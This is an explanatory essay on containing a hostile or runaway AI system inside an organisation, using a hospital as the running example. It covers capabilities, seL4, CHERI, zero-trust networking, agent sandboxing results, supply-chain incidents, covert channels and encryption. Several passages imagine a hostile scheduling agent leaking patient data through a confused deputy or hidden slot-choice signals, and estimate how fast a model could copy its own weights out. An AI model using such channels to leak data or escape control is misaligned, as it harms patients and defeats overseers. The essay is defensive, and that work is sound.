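Capabilities also remove a weakness that careful administration of access lists can't fix. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells the "nearly true story" that persuaded him of this. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain the problem. The compiler has permission to update the billing file, which customers can't touch. If a customer names the billing file for the debugging output, the system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

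The same thing could happen in the hospital, even with its four compartments, if a letter service printed both discharge letters for doctors and appointment reminders for the scheduling agent.

1. Discharge letters contain diagnoses, so the administrators put the letter service on the access list for patient records.
2. To order a reminder, the agent sends an address and the name of a file to enclose, normally directions to the clinic.
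3. The agent, now hostile, gives the name of a patient's discharge summary instead, with an address of its choosing.
4. The records system checks whether the letter service may read the summary. It may.
5. The letter service prints the summary and posts it.

The diagnosis leaked even though every check worked as designed. The letter service could use its own authority or the agent's, and nothing in the request showed which one it was using.

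With capabilities, the agent has to send a capability for the enclosure instead of its name. It has a capability for the directions but not for the summary, and it can't create one, so the attempt fails at step 3. According to Heiser, all mainstream operating systems use access lists and are open to this kind of misuse. However, capabilities don't prevent the leak if the letter service's programmer writes code that looks up enclosures using the service's own capability for the records.

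### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a small kernel built on capabilities, and Heiser, who wrote the 2026 account, leads work on it at UNSW Sydney. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, because its designers left out everything that could run outside it. File systems, network software and the drivers that operate devices all run as ordinary processes, each with its own capabilities. A fault in one of them doesn't give an intruder control of the kernel.

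At startup, seL4 gives capabilities for all free memory to one initial process, which divides them among the others. A process can derive a weaker capability from one it holds, pass it on, and later revoke it. The initial process can therefore remove a whole subsystem by revoking everything it gave that subsystem. Two partitions can communicate only if the designer sets up a channel. In the hospital, one computer could run the scheduling agent's Linux system in one virtual machine and the records software in another, connected only through a small checking program.

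seL4's distinguishing feature is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. One part of the proof shows that the C code does exactly what the specification describes. Another, produced by an automatic tool, shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users needn't trust the compiler. A third shows that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality, which means that without permission no program can alter another's data, interfere with its access to resources or read its confidential data. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 engineers completed the set of proofs for 64-bit Arm processors by finishing the confidentiality proof.

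The first proof of the C code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. No one will verify Linux this way any time soon.

The proof also rests on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware has to work as its makers describe. For the Arm version, about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel have to be correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, such as network cards, must do so correctly. Systems built on seL4 use hardware that confines such devices, but according to the foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proofs covers that hardware yet. The proofs also apply only to a single processor core,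 and the confidentiality proof does not cover information leaked through timing.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since the first proof in 2009, but defects in every category of code outside the proofs. One of these defects could crash the kernel on certain Intel-type machines, and according to the foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), it was present from version 4 to version 13. A later release, 17.0.0, fixed problems that the AI company Anthropic had reported, again in code that the proofs don't cover. The foundation is not a neutral judge of its own product, but it publishes the defects, and their distribution is what one would expect if the proofs work.

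In the one well-known public trial, in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone running the seL4 kernel, and none succeeded. The trial lasted only a few days, so it wasn't much of a test. The kernel's years of use in aircraft and, since 2024, in production cars are stronger evidence, although they mostly show that it is reliable and give little indication of how well it resists determined attackers.

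Even a perfect kernel only enforces the permissions it is given. If an administrator gives the scheduling agent a capability for the whole records database, seL4 will let the agent access all of it. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), keynote speaker Anjana Rajan warns that each component may behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

### Boundaries inside a program

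seL4 separates processes, but one process may contain dozens of software libraries by different authors, all sharing its memory. On an ordinary processor a program finds its data by using a bare number as an address. If it gets the number wrong, it reads or overwrites whatever happens to be there, and intruders have long exploited such errors. *Biting the CHERI bullet* cites a claim that they account for 70% of software vulnerabilities.

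CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, is a processor design that replaces the bare number with a capability. *A Formal CHERI-C Semantics for Verification* (2022) describes a capability as a memory address together with bounds and permissions, which the hardware checks at each use. A hidden tag marks the capability as genuine. If a program tampers with the capability, the tag disappears and the next attempt to use the capability fails. A program can narrow a capability but can't widen it. The letter service could give an image library a capability for only the part of memory that holds the hospital's logo. A flaw in the library would then not let an intruder read the diagnosis stored next to the logo.

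The chip company Arm has built a prototype, Morello. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) reports on a 12-month evaluation in which 15 teams from industry and academia moved software of their choice onto it. The hardware doesn't catch every memory error. The 2022 paper notes that CHERI alone did not detect a program using memory it had already released.

A more serious problem for separation is that software can leak capabilities. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) assumes that the hardware is secure and examines two operating systems that run on Morello. It found that one compartment could obtain another's capabilities either by searching memory for them or by exploiting a flaw in the software that connects libraries to a running program. "Unforgeable" means only that nobody can manufacture a capability. A program that finds a genuine one can use it, so the trusted computing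 base has to include the software that stores capabilities and passes them on.

### Carrying the separation across a network

All of this protects a single machine. The Partitioning Communication System, which the company Objective Interface Systems invented, extends the same guarantees to partitions on different machines. It builds on MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security), an architecture for machines that handle data of differing sensitivity on a separation kernel, and it has four policies, each of which applies from end to end:

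- Information flow: a partition can send data only to the partitions that the designer has authorised, on whatever machine they run.
- Data isolation: no other partition can read or alter the data, either in storage or on the way.
- Periods processing: when partitions take turns on shared equipment, nothing from one partition's turn remains for the next to find.
- Damage limitation: a failure in one partition does not spread to others.

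The software that enforces these policies has to run on every exchange, be impossible to bypass or alter, and be simple enough to evaluate. In the hospital, the radiology desk and a scanner could then behave as two partitions of one machine, even though a corridor and several switches separate them. The fourth policy, that a failure in one component stays local, is nearly word for word the conclusion of the argument for separation. Because the policy is a requirement for engineers to meet, it isn't evidence that they have met it.

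Large organisations more often use zero-trust networking. In the older design, a firewall guards the edge of the network and the machines inside mostly trust one another, so an intruder who takes over one office computer can try to break into all the others. Zero-trust networking applies the same checks to a request whether it comes from inside or outside the network. When the scheduling agent asks the records service whether someone is a patient, the agent first proves its identity with a key. An enforcement point then checks a central policy to see whether the agent may make that request to that service.

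Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, trace the networking ideas behind dividing systems into compartments. In a design called SANE, one central server decides who may contact whom, and the switches only enforce its decisions. Its successor, Ethane, was based on the argument that a policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. Another proposal, Off by Default, blocks all communication that a policy doesn't explicitly allow.

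In the hundred-compartment model, zero trust removes gateways, which is one of the most effective things a defender can do. But a captured machine still has its key, so it can prove its identity and do everything that identity allows. This weakness matters particularly with a runaway agent. Zero trust also creates a hub, because whoever controls the central policy can open every connection in the hospital. The policy server is therefore one of the first machines defenders should harden.

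### Isolating AI agents

Most agents that people run on their own computers have very little of this protection. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the software that runs the model to the kernel, and the agent's tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel. They argue that an agent's software should stay secure even when somebody manipulates the model, as an operating system does when a user is tricked.

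The researchers tested four agents on 16 attacks each. The attackers could only send messages or supply "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do. Before every run, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to a clean state, and a monitor in the machine's kernel recorded what the agent did. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any try worked. The totals below leave out attacks that didn't apply because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

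| Agent | Design | All attacks that succeeded | Attacks between users or skills | Attacks on the host system and the agent's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Security first, tools in sandboxes | 7 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Core of under 6,000 lines | 7 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

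Sandboxes evidently help, since the three agents that used them resisted nearly all the attacks in the last column. But NemoClaw puts one barrier around the whole agent and none inside it, so every attack by one user or skill on another still worked. An air gap around the hospital has the same limitation. None of the four kept one user's data from other users or stopped the agent from messaging strangers.

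The results depend on the recommended settings, which are mostly the defaults, and a careful owner could choose safer ones. They seem to depend less on the language model. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini-2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still succeeded, some after rewording. Pirch and colleagues blame the architecture. All four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted material into a single context, the text that the model works from, so one tool's output can influence what the agent does with the next. The researchers propose giving each use of a tool a fresh context with only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each process its own memory.

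Tran and colleagues propose putting enforcement outside the agent, since an agent that someone can manipulate can't be relied on to block its own leaks. All of an agent's requests and messages must pass through a "sidecar", a separate program that can allow a message, remove parts of it, refuse it or refer it to a person. The sidecar follows policies from a control plane, a central system that the agents can't reach. An agent starts with no connections and receives narrow, revocable capabilities, each specifying a destination, a kind of data and a purpose.

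Fixed rules can settle only the simple cases. Suppose the scheduling agent is allowed to book taxis for patients. A rule can stop it from contacting any firm but the approved one, yet the agent could still tell that firm that the passenger is coming for chemotherapy. The sidecar therefore has a second component that judges whether the information suits the recipient and the task. This component is less dependable than the fixed rules. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker may distort the context that the agent supplies and so get an improper request approved. They also acknowledge that the sidecar loses control of data once the data leaves the organisation, and that checking what comes in is much harder than checking what goes out. They present the architecture as a starting point for research and report no measurements of it.

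Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the older methods fit agents awkwardly, partly because the trusted computing base often includes the language model, which behaves probabilistically. They give the example of a model that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, a rate that would make a processor's memory-bounds checks useless for security. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

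Nobody can write an AI agent's permissions policy in advance, because its job changes with each request from its user. A phone app does one job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. To comment on one item in a project tracker, an agent needs permission to write in one box and nothing else. If the next request is for a summary, it needs different rights, and by then it may have read untrusted text that could influence which rights it asks for.

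Agents also lack the well-defined layers at which other systems enforce rules. A phone app has to request access to the camera, and the phone can refuse. An agent that uses a web browser turns a plain-language instruction into clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two attempts to supply the missing layer. In CaMeL and FIDES, the agent first writes a program for the task, which other software can analyse to see where data would go. ceLLMate instead checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, where a purchase can be recognised whatever clicks led to it. The first approach works only if the agent's tools have clear meanings, and the second needs information from the people who run the websites.

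The problem grows when agents talk to one another, which they often do in ordinary language because it lets them handle tasks nobody planned for. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that an observer who reads every message may still miss the coordination between them. The gateway to the hospital's records can check a request completely because it accepts only one kind of question. If the hospital replaced that question with a conversation between the scheduling agent and a records agent, the gateway would have to judge free text, which would require something like a language model. Until somebody solves that problem, it is safer to treat agents that converse freely as a single compartment, and to put the firm boundaries where messages can have a fixed form.

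## Why do compartments leak?

A compartment that exchanged nothing with the outside would be very secure but useless. The gateway to the hospital's records can fully check the one question the scheduling agent is allowed to ask. But the records compartment also installs updates from the database's maker, checks staff passwords with a central login server, sends backups to a storage company and lets in a technician twice a year. An intruder who controls any of these may reach the records without going through the gateway.

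The security researcher Daniel Geer argues in *A Rubicon* that risk comes from dependence, and that dependence is transitive. If a hospital depends on a storage company, and that company depends on a contractor who holds its master password, then the hospital depends on the contractor, even if nobody there has heard of him. A compartment's real boundary therefore includes every service it is allowed to contact and everything those services can reach. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues draw the boundary just as widely for groups of AI agents, counting a poisoned model update or a deceptive message to a developer as an attack on the system.

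The routes through this wider boundary that matter most here are software updates, shared logins and servers, software that many compartments use, people, and unintended channels.

### Updates from a trusted supplier

A software update brings new code into a compartment, and the machines there run it with the same permissions as the old version. Whoever controls the supplier can therefore control part of the compartment.

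In June 2017 attackers used this route to release malware now known as NotPetya. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how it reached the Danish shipping company Maersk. About a million businesses in Ukraine used a tax program called M.E.Doc. The attackers broke into the small firm that made it and planted malicious code in its updates. Maersk had the program on a computer in Odessa because it had to file Ukrainian tax returns. Within minutes the malware was disabling Maersk's computers in offices and ports around the world, and 17 of the company's 76 ports came to a standstill. The malware demanded a ransom, but it was meant to destroy, and victims could not get their data back.

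The damage went far beyond Ukraine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), which announces an indictment and so reports allegations, NotPetya cost three victims nearly $1 billion. One of them was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. It lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. Steinberg and colleagues also attribute the attack to Russia, but note that it hit the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom.

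The usual defence is to accept only updates that carry the supplier's digital signature. This stops impostors, but an intruder inside the supplier's own systems can sometimes get a malicious update signed too. Many organisations therefore also install each update on a few machines first and watch for problems. The delay leaves their other machines exposed to any flaws the update was meant to fix. NotPetya exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already issued patches. A worm called WannaCry had spread through the same flaw a month earlier, yet millions of systems still lacked the patch.

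It is safer to assume that some update will eventually be malicious and to limit what the updated program can reach. A tax program needs the company's accounts and a connection to the tax office. If Maersk's computer in Odessa had been able to contact nothing else, the company might have lost only that computer.

### Shared logins and servers

If a password works in two compartments, an attacker who steals it in one can use it to enter the other. NotPetya collected login details from the machines it infected and used them to enter others, so it could infect even machines that had the Windows patch.

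Maersk's network had few internal barriers to stop an attack from spreading. The company's IT executives had already complained of "insufficient network segmentation", and staff had planned and budgeted a redesign, but it never went ahead because such improvements did not count towards the IT executives' pay. When the attack came, staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, which was far too slow to contain it.

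Maersk's network also depended on about 150 servers called domain controllers, which mapped the network and controlled which users could access which systems. Each could restore itself from the others, so losing a few would hardly have mattered. NotPetya disabled all but one, which was in an office in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. The company put its costs at $250–300 million, which some staff reportedly thought too low.

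Steinberg and colleagues conclude that separate networks would have contained much of the damage. That is plausible, although their account relies heavily on one journalist's reporting. Dividing the network would also have achieved less if the same administrator passwords had still worked everywhere. The remedies for shared logins are separate administrator accounts for each compartment and credentials that expire quickly. The remedy for shared servers is to deliberately keep a recent copy offline, since Maersk had one only by luck.

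### The same software everywhere

Compartments can also fail together even when nothing passes between them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update to a program that watches for intruders on its customers' computers. The program has deep access to Windows, and the fault made the machines crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand. The customers were separate organisations with their own firewalls, but this did not protect them, because they had all installed the same program and allowed the same supplier to change it.

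*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in only two ways. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as flight control at an airport, or it can cascade from one machine to the next. Unique targets are easy to identify, so a state that is willing to pay can guard them. Cascades are harder to stop because they start among ordinary users at the edges of the network and spread fast when the machines are alike. At the time, Microsoft's Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States.

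Spare machines don't help against a cascade if they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted a mix of operating systems, and proposed that none should run on more than half of the computers in any critical industry or in government. Their report appeared under the name of a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in the antitrust courts, and many of its remedies concern competition, but the argument about cascades doesn't depend on those remedies.

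One objection to using varied systems is that each additional one is more software to buy, learn, configure and patch. *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents both sides of the debate. Aucsmith points out that an airline standardises its aircraft because variety is expensive, even though a design defect could ground every plane of one type.

Variety can also make security worse. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop whose participants recommended that the US Air Force go ahead with its plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. They believed most break-ins exploited mistakes in how machines were set up, and experts can check one standard set-up far more carefully than hundreds of different ones. But they had no data on how common such mistakes were, and they expected attackers to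 turn to flaws in the shared software once the easy mistakes were gone.

For that stage they recommended artificial diversity, in which each computer runs the same program but arranges it in memory at random. An attack that relies on a particular arrangement then usually fails. This avoids most of the cost of maintaining different products. But some attacks still succeed, and those that fail typically crash the program, which is a problem for a machine that has to keep running.

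Schneier, who co-wrote the original report, partly changed his mind in 2010. In *Software Monoculture*, he points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, patches and surroundings. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion that it might have reached. He also argues that two operating systems are little better than one, because the diversity that protects living things comes from hundreds of varieties or more. A network with two systems may even be less secure, because an intruder can get in through a flaw in either.

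A small calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets a worm take over every computer running it. If the hospital uses one system, it has a 10% chance of losing all its computers. If it splits them evenly between two systems whose flaws are independent, and keeps the halves apart, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. The expected loss is a tenth of the computers in both cases.

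Whether a second system helps depends on what the hospital fears. If both halves hold the patient records, a second system nearly doubles the chance that somebody steals them. If the hospital fears losing every operating theatre, a second system helps greatly, provided half the computers can keep the hospital going. For a runaway networked intelligence, the second fear is usually the larger, which favours Geer. But the benefit disappears if one half can be used to attack the other, and the earlier calculation of shared flaws in gateways showed how badly a random mixture can turn out.

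Geer's *A Rubicon*, written some fifteen years after the report on Microsoft, extends the argument beyond operating systems. It argues that a technology becomes hazardous simply because everyone has adopted it, and that even a common internet standard can be a single point of weakness. Schneier, arguing the other side, had already conceded that nobody can be on the internet without using its common protocols. Geer's distinction between accidents and attacks fits Maersk's domain controllers closely. Redundancy protects against random faults, but against an attacker who chooses the target it only copies the weakness. Stopping a cascade requires another way of doing the same job that doesn't fail for the same reasons. Geer supports a US Senate bill on running the most critical infrastructure by analogue, disconnected means, and he wants societies to keep using their manual alternatives regularly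 while they still have them. He compares these alternatives to firebreaks in a forest.

### People who carry data across

An air gap removes the network connection, but people still have to bring in updates and take out results. They act as the gateway, often without any of the checks that a network gateway would apply.

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the standard example of a leak. It targeted the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The control systems had no connection to the internet, so the Institute for Science and International Security, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, reasons that the worm would have had to travel on a removable drive. The plant took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service at a time that fits an Iranian official's account of when the attack happened. The timing suggests that the worm destroyed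 them but doesn't prove it.

The worm also spread far beyond its target. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) gives figures from the security company Symantec, which traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran. By the end of September 2010, the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, over 60,000 of them in Iran.

Many organisations responded by putting more emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and patches. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), this showed that they had not understood how the attack worked. The criticism is fair if they thought an air gap would keep such a worm out, but the gap at Natanz did have some value. ISIS thinks the worm could have taken months to get from office computers to the centrifuge controls, and once there it had no live connection to its makers. They therefore had to decide in advance what it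 would do. A small AI model on a memory stick would be less restricted, since it could adapt to what it found.

The sensible remedy is to guard every drive, laptop and visiting technician as a gateway. Staff can use only drives that belong to the compartment and check everything on a separate machine. A one-way link is often less risky because people no longer need the drives. People who grant access need similar rules, such as requiring a second person to approve any new connection to the records. These rules work only if the approvers read what they approve.

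### Channels that nobody intended

The last route needs no mistake by a supplier or an employee. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program can prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. This is the confinement problem. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

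Some of Lampson's leaks are simple, such as a program that stores the data and hands it over later. Others use channels with a legitimate purpose. For example, the owner has to receive a bill for the program's work, and the program could encode data in the amount. The subtlest leaks use covert channels. A program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which changes how fast another program on the same machine runs. The second program can measure these changes and decode them as ones and zeros.

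Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson calls it "quite impractical" because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak something. His workable rule is that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. This rule reflects the transitive dependence that Geer described more than forty years later. The customer has to decide everything that the program can put into the remaining channels.

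Suppose, for example, that the hospital's scheduling agent has turned hostile and wants to leak what patients have told it. Its messages to patients have a fixed form, so it can't write anything in them. But it chooses among eight free slots for each appointment, and each choice can carry three bits. If it makes 500 appointments a day, an accomplice who watches the clinic's online list of free slots can receive up to 1,500 bits, or nearly 190 bytes. The hospital can close this channel by having a fixed rule assign the first free slot, but then the agent can't find a slot that suits the patient.

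Closing every channel is rarely possible. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all the channels in even a moderately complex system, and programs that share a processor, a disk or a network cable inevitably affect one another's speed. Even seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels. Separate hardware removes many of these channels but costs more, and the compartments usually still share something.

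Adding noise slows a leak but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose a program sends one signal a second, and the noise is so strong that the receiver reads each signal correctly only 60% of the time. The capacity of such a channel is about 0.029 bits per signal, so with the best possible coding, a 256-bit encryption key gets through in about two and a half hours. If the receiver is right only 51% of the time, barely better than chance, it takes about ten days. Lampson observed that some encoding will work however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

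Defenders can, however, slow the channel, which Lampson suggests as an easier alternative to closing it. How much this helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, a channel carries 86,400 bits, or 10.8 kilobytes, a day. That is enough for more than 300 keys of 256 bits each, but almost nothing compared with the file of a large AI model.

| What leaks | Size | At 0.001 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1,000 bits per second |
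|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 17 minutes | 1 second | Under a second |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 3 days | 4 minutes | Under a second |
| A small AI model | 16 gigabytes | 4 million years | 4,100 years | 4 years |
| A large AI model | 500 gigabytes | 127 million years | 127,000 years | 127 years |

Limits on bandwidth therefore protect large secrets much better than small ones. Defenders who hold every unintended channel below 1,000 bits a second can be fairly confident that a large model won't copy itself out, even if it finds several such channels. But they can't be confident that a patient's diagnosis won't leak. They also can't be sure that closing the gateways will stop copies of a runaway system on shared hardware from coordinating, since an agreed signal to act takes a single bit.

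Keys are the most awkward case, because a key is small but can unlock data of any size. Someone who has already stolen an encrypted backup of the hospital's records only needs to get the 256-bit key out to read them.

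## What can strong encryption deny an intruder, and what can it not?

A strongly encrypted backup is useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. The data an intruder can read therefore depends on the keys it holds as well as the machines it can contact.

Secret-key encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. The most widely used secret-key cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST, the US standards institute, adopted in 2001. AES mixes each 16-byte block of data with material derived from the key, in 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the key's length. A program that captures an encrypted disk or listens on an encrypted line can see roughly how much data there is, but it can't read the data without the key.

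Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. In some common modes, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. The characters 1 and 9 differ by one bit in ordinary text encoding, so an intruder who knows where the dose appears in a prescription could change a 1 to a 9 without being able to read the message. Modern systems therefore attach a tag, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

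Any machine that can check a tag with a secret key can also use that key to produce one. If the radiology desk and all the scanners shared a key, one captured scanner could send valid commands to the rest.

Public-key methods remove this problem by using two related keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it. Browsers use public-key methods to agree on a secret key with a website they have never contacted, and then switch to a cipher such as AES. The owner can also create a digital signature with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

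RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, can do both. Here is a signature with toy numbers. The radiology desk picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. From the primes it calculates a private number, 7, chosen so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign command number 4, the desk raises 4 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

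4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The scanner cubes the signature and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which matches the command.

A forger needs the 7 and would get it by splitting 33 into its primes. That is easy for 33 but much harder for the usual RSA product, which has 617 digits. Real systems also sign a short fingerprint of the whole command instead of the command itself.

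### A captured office computer

Suppose a hostile program takes over an office computer in the hospital, and a badly written firewall rule lets that computer contact the scanners and the backup storage. Network separation has failed, so the encryption keys are the only remaining protection.

The program can copy last night's backup but can't read it, because the key is inside the records compartment. If it alters a message on its way to the pharmacy, the tag no longer matches. It can send a scanner an order to start, but it can't sign the order. It also can't install its own software as an update, because the scanner accepts only updates signed by the manufacturer.

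The program could instead record a genuine command and send it again the next day. The signature would still be valid, so each command also has to contain the scanner's name and a serial number that the scanner accepts only once. The scanner must also protect its copy of the desk's public key, because an intruder who can replace that copy with its own public key can sign any command and the scanner will accept it.

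Separate keys limit how much an intruder can read. If a hospital encrypts the records of each of its 20 clinics under a different key, a program that captures one clinic's computer can read only that clinic's records, whereas a single shared key would let it read the records of all 20.

### Trying every key

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁸ trials a second, far more than an intruder could plausibly manage, trying them all would take

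3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds,

which is about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the right key turns up halfway through.

Cleverness doesn't speed up this search if the cipher is sound. A key that is wrong by a single bit produces output as meaningless as any other wrong key, so no guess is better than another. More hardware shortens the search only in proportion to the number of machines. A trillion times as many machines would cut the time to about 11 years, and the defender could restore the original margin by adding 40 bits to the key. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, describes this imbalance as the great strength of cryptography, since each added bit adds very little work for the defender and doubles the attacker's. With 256-bit keys, the search takes more than 10⁵¹ years.

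All this assumes that no method is much faster than trying every key, which nobody has proved for any cipher in ordinary use. The one-time pad is provably secret, but it needs a random key as long as all the data it protects. A more intelligent adversary threatens encryption by finding a shortcut, and shortcuts are much more likely in some kinds of cryptography than in others.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) compares public-key and secret-key encryption using five imagined worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In "Cryptomania", public-key encryption is possible. In "Minicrypt", some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is enough for secret-key ciphers and digital signatures, but two strangers can't agree on a secret while someone listens. In the other three worlds, no encryption works. Most researchers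 doubt that we live in one of those three, because functions that seem hard to reverse are varied and easy to find. Public-key encryption depends on a handful of highly structured problems, so it could fail much more easily.

Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reaches the same view by considering how ciphers are designed. Secret-key ciphers are deliberately messy, and according to the post, many more hours of raw intelligence probably won't break them. A public-key scheme needs a tidy mathematical object with a trapdoor, and too few people have studied even the older schemes to rule out better attacks.

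The hospital would cope with Minicrypt much better than the internet would. Its compartments are known in advance, so staff could load secret keys into each machine by hand, and signed commands would still work.

### Quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer, a machine that exploits the physics of very small particles, to factor large numbers efficiently. It could break the numbers used in real encryption into their prime factors, as 33 breaks into 3 × 11. The same approach defeats elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main basis of today's public-key systems. An intruder with such a machine could read recorded key exchanges and forge signatures.

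Quantum computers would weaken AES much less. The best general quantum search needs about the square root of the number of trials an ordinary search needs, so finding a 128-bit key would take around 2⁶⁴ sequential steps. At a million steps a second, that is roughly half a million years. Doubling the key length restores the original margin.

No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to break RSA, but estimates of the size needed have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that some scientists expect a machine that can break RSA by the end of the decade or soon after, while others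 think one may never arrive.

An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once quantum computers can break the encryption, so replacing current key exchange methods is the most urgent job. This work is well under way. NIST's new standard, ML-KEM, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH. The new signature standards are less common, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to forge a signature in the past.

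For confining a runaway system, however, signatures matter at least as much as secrecy, because they determine who can command a scanner or update its software. A scanner installed this year may still be running when a large quantum computer exists, and the hospital may not be allowed to change its software, so it is worth buying equipment now that checks post-quantum signatures. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* lists the deadlines the US government has set for its own systems. The most important federal systems must switch to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and the rest must follow by 2035.

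Separation helps in the meantime, because an intruder can't later decrypt what it never managed to copy.

### AI as a codebreaker

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two new attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, at a cost of about $100,000 each. The findings made Schneier's statement from eight weeks earlier, in June 2026, out of date. He had written that AI was changing computer security but "isn't advancing cryptography".

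One attack was on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. The model found one within about 60 hours of work. This cut the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version, a test size, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

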